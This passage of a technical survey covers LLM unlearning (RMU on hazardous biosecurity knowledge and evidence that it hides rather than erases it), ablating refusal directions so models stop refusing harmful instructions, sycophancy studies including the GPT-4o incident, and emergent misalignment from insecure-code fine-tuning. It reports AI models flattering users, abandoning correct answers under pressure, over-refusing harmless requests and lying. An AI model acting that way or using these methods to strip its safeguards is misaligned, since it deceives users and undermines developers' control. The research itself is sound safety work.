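RMU therefore doesn't give the model a beginner's knowledge of the subject. Someone who knew no virology would say so, or guess in complete sentences. The first version of the method was meant to imitate a beginner by pushing activations along the difference between prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism". Experiments showed that this direction contributed nothing and that the method worked by making the activations longer, so the later version uses a random direction instead.

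RMU's success depends heavily on the length of the target. With this length (*c*) fixed at 6.5, Dang and colleagues found that RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr but not at later layers, where activations are longer than 6.5. They proposed Adaptive RMU, which sets the target's length to a multiple of the original activation's length. At layer 7, Adaptive RMU with a multiple of five lowered biosecurity accuracy to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for ordinary RMU, but MMLU accuracy was also lower (55.0% versus 56.8%).

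The scrambling can also spread to harmless questions. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) shows that one token from the forgotten topic in such a question can make the model misbehave. The paper compares these tokens to backdoor triggers, which are inputs that set off a hidden behavior. They also resemble the refusal triggers that make models reject harmless requests, though a user who gets a refusal at least knows what happened. The paper proposes adding random noise during training to make models less sensitive to these tokens.

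### Knowledge that is hidden rather than gone

The Center for AI Safety contrasted unlearning with refusal training on the benchmark's web page and wrote that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". Early evidence seemed to support this. An automated jailbreak got a fluent answer from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. Linear classifiers also did little better than chance at identifying the correct answers from the unlearned models' activations.

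The jailbreak's failure is weak evidence that RMU removed the knowledge. The attack improves a prompt by measuring how small changes to it affect the output. If the activations barely depend on the prompt, as RMU intends, those measurements barely show which changes would help. The attack would then fail even if all the knowledge were still in the weights.

*The WMDP Benchmark* itself suggested that RMU may obscure knowledge more than delete it, since the method changes only three layers. Further training on cybersecurity text restored the lost accuracy, but the model could have relearned the subject from that text instead of recovering hidden knowledge. A later set of tests, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, avoided this problem by changing the activations without teaching the model anything. RMU models regained substantial biosecurity accuracy, while comparable random changes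 had no significant effect. NPO also left recoverable knowledge, but the tests didn't confirm any recovery after gradient difference.

At least part of the knowledge therefore survives RMU. Recovery of this kind is usually incomplete, so RMU probably destroys some knowledge and hides the rest. Hiding it may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, where users can't edit weights or activations, but it is much less reassuring when anyone can download the weights.

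### Adding or ablating a concept while the model forgets

If almost any direction works as a target for RMU, a developer could choose one that means something. In a later paper, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, tried this with directions for truthfulness, sentiment, refusal and several other concepts. They found each direction *v* by training a linear classifier to separate two sets of prompts, such as questions with true answers and questions with false ones. They then replaced RMU's random target for the forget text with one of two others:

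- Addition: *h*₀ + *cv*
- Ablation: *h*₀ − *c*⟨*h*₀, *v*⟩*v*

At *c* = 1, the second target is the activation that directional ablation would produce, so the training would build an ordinary projection into the weights. But for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal, the researchers used values of *c* between 40 and 120. With *c* = 50, their setting for truthfulness in Zephyr, an activation that scores 0.2 along *v* gets a target score of 0.2 − 50 × 0.2 = −9.8, whereas erasure would set the target score to 0. In this report's terms, this "ablation" is an extreme reversal, so the experiment compares two kinds of reversal rather than reversal with removal.

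The table shows what happened to Zephyr-7B. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and the WMDP column combines biosecurity and cybersecurity.

| Target | TruthfulQA | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |
| Random vector added | 55.9 | 25.6 | 55.9 |
| Truth vector added | 62.3 | 28.2 | 54.9 |
| Random vector ablated | 55.6 | 50.2 | 57.7 |
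| Truth vector ablated | 40.0 | 32.9 | 52.0 |

Adding the truth vector raised the TruthfulQA score by 7.3 points, and ablating it lowered the score by 15.0. Random vectors changed the score by less than one point, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. Both truth interventions also lowered hazardous knowledge considerably. In Mistral-7B, adding the vector again raised the score by 7.3 points, while ablating it lowered the score by 5.2.

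Addition lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by 3.5 points, but adding a random vector lowered it by 2.5, so most of the loss came from the unlearning itself. Ablation reduced the score by 6.4 points, or 19% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and removed less of the hazardous knowledge than addition did. As in the clarifying-question experiment, the random control for ablation is weak because it changes so little of the activation, which is presumably why it led to almost no unlearning.

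The actual gain in truthfulness may be somewhat smaller than 7.3 points, because the researchers used half of the TruthfulQA questions to find the truth vector and the multiple-choice test may include some of them. On written answers to the other half, adding the vector improved several measures of word overlap with reference answers by an average of 5.3 points, compared with 2.0 for a random vector.

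In the sentiment test, the models labeled film reviews as positive or negative. Adding a vector for positive sentiment made Zephyr label 44.9% of negative reviews as positive, up from 13.3%. Adding the opposite vector made it label 26.5% of positive reviews as negative, up from 4.3%. With random vectors, these rates were 16.8% and 1.8%, so the sentiment vectors biased the model in the chosen direction.

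The ablation results for sentiment need a different interpretation from the one in the paper. Dang and colleagues report that ablating the negative vector made the model more positive, and that ablating the positive vector made it more negative. But the two vectors are exact opposites, and reversing *v* leaves the ablation target unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel:

⟨*h*₀, −*v*⟩(−*v*) = ⟨*h*₀, *v*⟩*v*

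The two ablations are therefore the same intervention, and the two Zephyr models have identical scores on MMLU and WMDP. Ablation made the model worse at judging sentiment without giving the developer control over which way it erred. Its accuracy fell from 82.5% to 44.2% on negative reviews and from 91.6% to 66.6% on positive ones.

Refusal produced the most extreme side effects. Adding a refusal vector made Llama-3-8B refuse 100% of a set of harmless instructions, up from 3.8%. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%, almost the same accuracy as with a random vector. Ablating the refusal vector cut refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9%, while ablating a random one had no effect. The researchers counted only refusal phrases, so the drop in refusals doesn't show that the answers were useful or even coherent.

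The forget text consisted of documents about biology and hacking, not about any of these behaviors. The retain loss kept activations stable on Wikipedia text, but it evidently didn't protect the model's behavior on instructions and film reviews. Even a random target can have such effects. With one random vector, Mistral-7B failed to give a valid label for 93.2% of positive reviews. In a test of social stereotypes, adding an anti-stereotype vector lowered the same model's rate of stereotyped answers from 60.8% to 36.6%, but a random vector lowered it to 46.8%, more than half of that drop.

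Developers' choice of target can therefore cause a second change alongside forgetting, whether or not they intend it. Steering with the same concept vectors also changed truthfulness but didn't selectively remove hazardous knowledge. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their trained versions may also mask the knowledge instead of erasing it.

### Forgetting facts and losing a tendency

Toxicity, like flattery, is a tendency that isn't tied to one subject. Atil and colleagues argue that removing it requires a different training objective from removing hazardous knowledge, and they cite evidence that models represent the two differently. For instance, post-training leaves the places where a model stores facts largely unchanged but considerably shifts the directions associated with refusal.

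They first tried an RMU-style objective on toxic text, which cut toxicity by only 2–3%. They then used the penalty on squared toxicity scores described earlier, which pushes activations on toxic text toward being orthogonal to a toxicity direction. This penalty cut toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model.

The second objective used a separate direction for each of nine layers: three early, three middle and three late. In Llama 3.1 8B, the toxicity directions at most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so the direction found at one layer would be a poor approximation of the direction at another. Training on one or two layers left toxicity near its original level. Groups of three or more worked better on average, though the choice of layers mattered nearly as much as the number.

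Their combined score for forgetting and remaining accuracy, where higher is better, shows a more modest improvement:

| Model | Original | RMU | Layer-specific directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Only Llama improved much. Mistral also had one of the largest reductions in toxicity, so lost capability must have canceled most of the benefit there. The training also didn't always achieve its geometric goal. In Qwen, the penalty at some late layers rose above 80, which means activations on toxic text still had large toxicity scores.

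A plausible reason RMU suits knowledge better is that a developer may accept gibberish in reply to a question about making a pathogen, since the aim is to withhold the answer. When a prompt invites abuse, the developer wants a normal, civil reply, and training toward a random target doesn't teach the model to write one. RMU also trains the model to become incoherent when it reads toxic text, but a model can start an abusive reply before there is any toxic text to read. By contrast, reducing one component of the activation leaves the rest available for writing a sensible answer.

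But the experiment doesn't isolate this difference. The two objectives differ in both the target and the number of layers, and the tests with one or two layers suggest that the number of layers explains a good part of the gap. *Beyond forgetting* also changed refusal and sentiment dramatically by redirecting activations at a single layer. So redirection can change a tendency if the target is related to it, and the poor result for toxicity may be mainly due to the use of random targets.

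RMU did not do much better on knowledge in the same study. It raised Mistral's combined score for hazardous knowledge from 0.28 to 0.40 but changed the other three models' scores by at most 0.01. Atil and colleagues designed a variant that matches the angle of the activations instead of their exact position and adjusts α during training. It had the best score on three models but scored zero on Llama, which means Llama's general accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing. The best α for their toxicity objective ranged from 0.41 for Olmo to 78 for Mistral, so a setting that works for one model may not work for another.

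To reduce a tendency, a developer should first find the directions along which it varies and then check several layers, because scrambling activations on examples of the tendency achieves little. For knowledge, a method that disrupts everything about the topic makes more sense, because no single direction is likely to contain a whole subject, but this also damages neighboring subjects. The evidence supports these conclusions, but not the broader one that knowledge needs one method and tendencies need another.

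### When unlearning refusals spreads to other topics

A tendency such as refusal can also be hard to change in only one domain. For example, the developer of a medical chatbot may want it to stop refusing medical questions but keep its other refusals. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tested such a change in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They applied NPO with a model's own refusals in one domain as the forget set, then measured refusals in seven domains.

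Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had fairly contained effects. In Mistral-7B, the refusal rate fell from 67% to 6% for cybersecurity and from 94% to 64% for general safety prompts, but changed little in the other domains. The effects of unlearning general safety refusals spread much further. The table shows refusal rates before unlearning, after unlearning, and after a third version of the training that added refusals from the other domains and some harmless instructions as retain data.

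| Model and domain | Before | Safety refusals unlearned | With retain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, safety (target) | 94% | 37% | 41% |
| Mistral, cybersecurity | 67% | 10% | 70% |
| Mistral, bias | 97% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen, safety (target) | 98% | 18% | 16% |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 93% | 13% | 55% |
| Qwen, bias | 100% | 62% | 70% |

MMLU accuracy fell by about one point or less when the models unlearned safety refusals, so it barely reflected the spillover. Mushtaq and colleagues conclude that retain data largely restored the other refusals, but unevenly. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals returned completely, while its refusals of biased prompts recovered only about 30% of their loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers, combined with the same kind of retain data, restored Mistral's refusals of biased prompts almost completely, to 96%, but lowered MMLU accuracy somewhat more.

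The spillover matched how much the domains overlapped inside the model. At an early layer of Mistral, the direction for general safety was similar to the activations for all the other domains, while the cybersecurity direction was similar mainly to the safety activations. This pattern is suggestive, but it comes from only two target domains and has not been tested as a way to predict spillover. Still, comparing activations across domains before training takes little compute and could help a developer decide which refusals are most important to include in the retain data.

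## Reducing sycophancy without losing the ability to learn from evidence

Sycophancy is the tendency to give a user's opinions or wishes more weight than they deserve. A sycophantic chatbot may praise weak work, endorse a bad plan, or abandon a correct answer because the user objects. Researchers have studied the last of these most thoroughly, because answers to factual questions can be checked. The opposite error is rejecting a valid correction. Both errors can occur on the same question, so a developer can't separate them by topic, the way they might separate medical refusals from cybersecurity refusals.

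A model should change its answer in response to a user only if the user's message gives it a good reason to. "Are you sure?" gives it almost no reason, while a passage from a reliable source gives it a strong one. Suppose two models each abandon 10% of their correct answers when a user objects, but when shown a reliable source, one corrects 80% of its wrong answers and the other only 10%. The first distinguishes evidence from mere objections fairly well, while the second rarely changes its answer for either. A test that only challenges correct answers would give both models the same score, and it would give a perfect score to a model that ignored users completely.

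### How firmness hides influence

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate how strongly a suggestion influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer. For a multiple-choice question, they define

gap = log *p*(model's own answer) − log *p*(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. For example, a push of 2 overturns an answer with a gap of 1 but not one with a gap of 5. In the second case, the model's own answer goes from about 148 times as likely as the suggested one to about 20 times as likely. The suggestion had just as much influence as in the first case, even though the model's answer stayed the same.

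Yao and colleagues measured both quantities in 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models, which have had only initial training on text, to released chatbots. Later training multiplied the typical lead of a model's answer over the runner-up by about two to twenty, although accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets. When the question itself contained a claim, the chatbots switched answers less often than their base models, but the claim pushed them no less. Their larger leads also make their wrong answers harder to correct.

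When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every version with further training gave them up more often than its base model did. When the user named a wrong alternative instead, the further-trained versions changed 61–100% of their correct answers. Some gave up their most confident answers almost as readily as their least confident ones, which is hard to explain as a reasonable response to evidence.

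Models therefore defer to claims in a question before any training on human approval, but they seem to learn to give in to objections mostly in later training. A developer could perhaps prevent them from giving in to objections by changing that later training. Deference to claims in the question is harder to undo because even the base model has it.

### Measuring yielding and updating separately

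*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) tests for both errors with two-turn conversations. The model first answers a question without feedback. If the answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks "Are you sure?" The yielding rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. If the answer is wrong, the model gets a note that supports the correct answer, and the updating rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects. In a second version of the updating test, the same note begins with "I think", as if it were the user's own claim.

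The questions came from four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about obscure subjects), EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) and AQuA (math word problems). These are the average rates before any intervention:

| Model | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
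| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3 yielded far less than the other three models but updated on evidence only somewhat less, so its resistance was not just a general tendency to update less. All four models updated less when the evidence appeared to come from the user.

The notes always supported the correct answer, so a model that followed every note would get a perfect updating score. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a model would reject a false note.

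### Training against pressure

Ma and colleagues then used DPO to train models on preference pairs that favored keeping correct answers under pressure, pairs that favored updating on evidence, or both (joint training). The table shows the percentage-point changes for Llama-3.1-8B on held-out questions.

| Training and dataset | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
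| Against pressure, TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| Against pressure, PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Against pressure, EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Against pressure, AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| Joint, TruthfulQA | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| Joint, PopQA | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| Joint, EX-FEVER | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Joint, AQuA | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

The EX-FEVER result is the most alarming. Before training, on a separate set of questions from the same dataset, the model abandoned 91.2% of its correct answers under pressure without evidence and fixed 79.9% of its wrong ones when shown the evidence. If the rates on the test questions started out similar, training lowered them to about 58% and 26%. The model would then abandon correct answers more often than it fixed wrong ones. Measuring only how often it abandoned correct answers would have made this look like a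 large improvement.

On AQuA, a worked solution lost much more of its effect when it began with "I think" than when it was presented as a reference note. The objections in this experiment also began with "I think". The model had apparently learned to discount statements that began this way, rather than to check whether the user had given a reason.

The trade-off isn't inevitable, since training against pressure improved both behaviors on PopQA. Across the 16 combinations of model and dataset, this training reduced yielding in 12, but in 9 of those it also lowered at least one updating rate. Those 9 include very small drops, such as the 3 points on TruthfulQA. Training only on updating often raised both updating and yielding. On AQuA, for example, it raised Llama-3.1's updating on reference notes by 15.0 points and its yielding by 11.7.

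Joint training was clearly better, improving all three measures in 9 of the 16 combinations, compared with 3 for training against pressure alone. The trade-off can persist under joint training, as Ma and colleagues stress, but both kinds of example still belong in the training data. They play the same role as the harmless look-alikes in refusal training.

Supervised fine-tuning on just the preferred answers has the same problem as DPO. It reduced yielding in 13 combinations and lowered at least one updating rate in 9 of them. Its effects were milder for Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER, where yielding fell by 10.5 points and updating by 9.5 to 9.9.

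The Qwen3 results suggest that training can harm a model that already does well. DPO intended to make it resist pressure instead raised its yielding rate on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points, even though Qwen3 had the most training pairs for this purpose. Supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred answers lowered the rate slightly on three datasets, so the harm may have come from reducing the probability of the rejected answers, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

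### Shared components and steering

To find out why the two behaviors change together, Ma and colleagues estimated how much each neuron contributed to yielding and to updating. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 most important neurons for yielding were also among the 50 most important for updating, depending on the model. Each model has at least 229,000 neurons, so two random sets of 50 would almost never share one. The average activation changes caused by pressure and by evidence also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities from 0.40 to 0.84.

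Some of this overlap may be due to the model receiving a second message, whatever it contained. The researchers compared each model's activations after pressure or evidence with its activations when there was no second message. A neutral reply would have been a useful control.

Overlapping directions make steering imprecise. Suppose the yielding direction is (1, 0) and the updating direction is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.6. Subtracting the yielding direction lowers the activation's score for yielding by 1 but also lowers its score for updating by 0.6. Removing the overlap first, as researchers did with the two refusal directions, gives

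(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

Subtracting this vector lowers the yielding score by 0.64 and leaves the updating score unchanged.

Ma and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA with 36 combinations of model, target behavior and place in the network. They called a result selective if both updating rates rose and yielding didn't. The correction increased the number of selective combinations from 5 to 10. In the best corrected result for Llama-3.1, yielding fell by 9.4 points, while updating rose by 4.5 points for reference notes and 1.5 for user claims.

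These gains amount to only a few of the 120 test questions. Llama-3.1 abandoned about five fewer correct answers and corrected one to three more wrong ones. Qwen3's best result was one more correction of each kind and no change in yielding. Gemma did best without the correction. The experiment shows that selective steering is possible in principle, but not that it works reliably.

### Sycophancy as updating on weak evidence

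*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that this entanglement is to be expected, because a model revises its answers in response to any information in its context. On this account, factual sycophancy happens when the model gives too much weight to a user's bare assertion.

One study took questions that four commercial models could answer correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. The results changed little whether the models expected the user or only a private grader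 to see the answer. Seeking the user's approval therefore can't fully explain why the models adopted wrong answers.

Comparisons between models showed the same pattern. On a mix of questions that the models initially got right and wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it gave a textbook or an expert barely more weight than an unsupported user. System prompts against sycophancy that mentioned only the user also made models less responsive to other sources.

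Shapira and colleagues then tried removal. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they looked for weights whose deletion would make sycophantic answers less likely. For a weight *w*, they estimated the effect of deletion as

−*w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the model's prediction error on sycophantic answers. They left alone the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set 1,000 of the others to zero, about one in ten million.

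This tiny edit reduced sycophancy on new questions and new kinds of pressure, with little change on general benchmarks. But it also made the models less likely to accept correct information from experts, reference works and tools, although the researchers had used no such examples to choose the weights. When they repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with different samples. Sycophancy and accepting information from credible sources therefore depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

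Removing sycophancy does not necessarily avoid the trade-off that Ma and colleagues found when training the opposite behavior. If the same weights support both sycophancy and learning from evidence, deleting them damages both.

Even the claim that models weigh evidence may overstate what they do. Yao and colleagues found that a sentence that merely mentioned an answer, "One of the listed options is B", had at least half as much influence as a professor's endorsement of it. Much of what looks like deference in those smaller models may be priming. Shapira and colleagues also found no consistent evidence that excessive praise and validation depend on the same weights as factual deference. Their results, like those of Ma and colleagues, therefore provide little evidence about how to stop a chatbot from flattering people.

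### Teaching a model to reason about the user's claim

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured overcorrection. They took 1,000 questions that a model had answered incorrectly, added the correct answer as the user's tentative suggestion ("I think the answer is …, I am not sure"), and counted how often the model accepted it. Models fine-tuned on examples of disagreeing with mistaken users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections.

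Their own method, SMART, trains a model to reason before it answers. A search procedure first generates many lines of reasoning, exploring more alternatives where the model is uncertain. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct final answers and each step that reduces uncertainty about the answer. If *H* is the entropy of the model's distribution over answers, a measure of how uncertain it is, a step earns

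reward = *H*(before the step) − *H*(after the step)

A step that cuts the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5 would earn 0.5 before normalization. A model can become more certain of a wrong answer, so the reward for a correct final answer is essential.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first column gives accuracy when the question contains a user's mistaken claim.

| Method | Accuracy despite a false claim | Correct suggestions accepted |
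|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

When prompted to think step by step, the model still accepted most suggestions, true or false. SMART did best on both measures, and its accuracy when given a false claim was close to the 56.7% that the original model reached without one. This is the strongest evidence that a developer can reduce both errors at once.

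The acceptance test is flawed, however, because a hesitant user who names the right answer offers no evidence for it. The model therefore has good reason to accept the suggestion only if it can confirm it from its own knowledge. The test by Ma and colleagues is better in this respect because it supplies the evidence. The results of the first test also omit the unmodified model's acceptance rate, which makes it hard to say how much fine-tuning lowered it.

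### When an instruction backfires

The cheapest intervention is to tell the model not to be sycophantic. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested this with yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, where no answer is plainly correct. They appended a claim that the answer was yes or that it was no, with varying degrees of confidence but no supporting argument, and computed

*S* = log₁₀ [*P*(yes | user suggests yes) / *P*(yes | user suggests no)]

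If a model answers yes 80% of the time after the first suggestion and 40% after the second, *S* is log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30. A score of zero means the suggestion has no effect overall, and a negative score means the model tends to contradict the user.

Telling models "Do not be sycophantic. Do not let the user's premise influence your final answer" moderately reduced sycophancy in some of them but increased it in Llama 4 Scout. Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected and became more likely to disagree with whatever the user suggested. The instruction helped least when the user sounded most certain, which is also when models tended to be most sycophantic.

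A longer prompt worked better. It included ten worked examples in which the model considered what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite or made no suggestion. This brought Llama's score down to 0.07 or less for moderately and highly confident claims. Haiku still overcorrected, with a score of −0.374 for the most confident claims. That means it answered yes only about 40% as often when the user was certain of yes as when the user was certain of no.

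Bhalla and Gligorić checked whether the longer prompt also made a model ignore real evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to arguments for and against a claim, but they ran this check on only one model and 100 questions. The comparison between the prompts is also uneven, because the short instruction required a one-word answer and the longer one let the model reason first.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5

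The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product began with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

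This was removal in its purest form, and it was possible because OpenAI still had the weights from before the update.

OpenAI's explanations of the cause are less conclusive. It first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It later described several changes that had each looked beneficial but may together have made the model sycophantic. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI called this an "early assessment".

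The timing and the rollback make it very likely that the update caused the change in behavior, but they can't show which part of the update caused it. Finding that out would require training versions that each leave out one change, and OpenAI's accounts describe no such experiment. An outside critique, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, likewise concludes that OpenAI explained its decision to launch the update better than it explained how the sycophancy arose.

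The launch decision shows how ordinary tests can miss sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, its other evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

For GPT-5, released later in 2025, OpenAI tried reversal. It scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to the system card passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. Users then complained that the model was too cold, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. OpenAI responded by adding phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start". It said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, according to the announcement a user quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*.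 The same user complained that "Great question!" had started appearing in responses.

The training against flattery may have overcorrected and made GPT-5 cold, but GPT-5 was a new model that differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and the complaints came from people who were used to the older model's manner. If OpenAI's internal tests were accurate, the model could become warmer without becoming more sycophantic, so reducing sycophancy didn't require making it cold. However, Ma and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be warmer made them less reliable and more sycophantic.

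A cold model can also still accept valid corrections, so complaints about GPT-5's tone don't show how it handled evidence. To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to compare two versions of GPT-5 that differed only in the sycophancy reward, measuring how warm they were, how easily they gave in to pressure, and how willing they were to update on evidence.

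## Keeping a behavior from being learned in the first place

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used to train models for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward was meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style, but when OpenAI compared answers to the same task, the reward tended to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

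OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. Developers also reuse model-written answers as fine-tuning examples, which can reinforce such a habit. OpenAI found many of these mentions in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained creature words. The last two changes address the cause, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found it. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of goblins. The instruction doesn't change the weights, and OpenAI published a command that removes it for users who want the creatures back. Retiring the personality wasn't enough, since GPT-5.5 launched without it and still mentioned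 goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI's account is good evidence about the cause, but it doesn't show how well the fix worked because it gives no figures for a model trained without the reward.

A word filter suits the goblin habit because the habit consists of using particular words, though even here OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Often a developer can't discard the data because the same examples teach both a useful skill and an unwanted trait. Several methods are meant to let the model learn the skill without the trait.

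### Ablating a trait or supplying it during training

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it lie, praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, tried to prevent it by deleting the unwanted concepts while the model trains. They compared activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning, split the differences into their main directions, and read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each. Some directions responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model again, replacing each activation *h* at the chosen layers with

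*h*′ = *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

The columns of *Q* are the unwanted directions, so with a single column the projection is directional ablation. During backpropagation, the projection also removes the components of the gradients along those directions. After training, the developer removes the projection and runs the model normally.

The method reduced misaligned answers 18-fold in a Qwen model and 6-fold in a Mistral model, and both could still write insecure code. Models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned at the same level of code vulnerability, so less training doesn't explain the result. The method also helped with misleading patterns in multiple-choice data, such as a link between gender and profession. Accuracy on questions that reversed the pattern sometimes rose from near 0% to near 100%. The method failed when the researchers couldn't isolate the right directions, such as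 those that distinguish two kinds of grammar question.

Preventative steering does the opposite. It adds the unwanted trait's vector *v* at strength α throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterward:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Suppose a model scores 1 on a trait direction of length 1, and the training examples fit best at a score of 5.

| During training | Change the weights learn | Score afterward |
|---|---|---|
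| No intervention | +4 | 5 |
| Ablation to zero | 0 | 1 |
| Add 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Add 6 | −2 | −1 |

Adding 4 supplies everything the examples call for, so the weights have nothing left to learn along this direction. Ablation holds the score at zero whatever the weights do, so changing them along this direction can't reduce the training loss. Both leave the model at its original score once the intervention ends. Adding 6 makes the weights compensate downward, which turns prevention into reversal. (The example assumes that the model can't fit the data in some other way.)

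In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested the method on a side effect of teaching a model new facts, which is that the model may also become more likely to make things up. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about recent events, which raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93%, and then compared two ways of returning hallucination to its original level. Subtracting a hallucination vector while running the finished model cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and lowered its MMLU score. Adding the vector during training left accuracy at 79% and preserved the MMLU score.

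They also tried preventative steering on clean medical data that didn't encourage any bad trait. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to about zero, as expected from the last row of the table. MMLU scores hardly changed, but MMLU doesn't measure whether the model had become too reluctant to agree or to answer.

### Why opposite operations can have the same effect

The researchers who introduced preventative steering suggested that ablation sometimes works as a form of preventative steering. If a model normally scores −2 on a direction for evil, ablating that direction raises the score to zero, which steers the model slightly toward evil.

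Casademunt tested this explanation by separating two effects of concept ablation, changing the activations and blocking gradients along the deleted directions. In one of the two models, changing only the activations worked nearly as well as the full method. In the other, it didn't reduce misalignment at all, but blocking only the gradients gave most of the full method's benefit.

Casademunt then replaced the ablation with a constant vector based on the average component that ablation would remove. Subtracting the vector worked in the first model, while adding it worked in the second. In both, the vector had to be about three to five times its original length to come close to the full effect. She concludes that ablation may steer toward misalignment in one model and away from it in the other, and says she doesn't fully understand why blocking gradients worked in only one model. The resemblance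 to preventative steering therefore explains only some of the results.

Preventative steering and ablation may therefore suit different problems. Casademunt suggests that preventative steering may work better when the trait helps the model fit the data, as misalignment does when the data is insecure code. Ablation makes more sense when the model shouldn't use a kind of information at all, such as gender when it chooses a pronoun for a profession.

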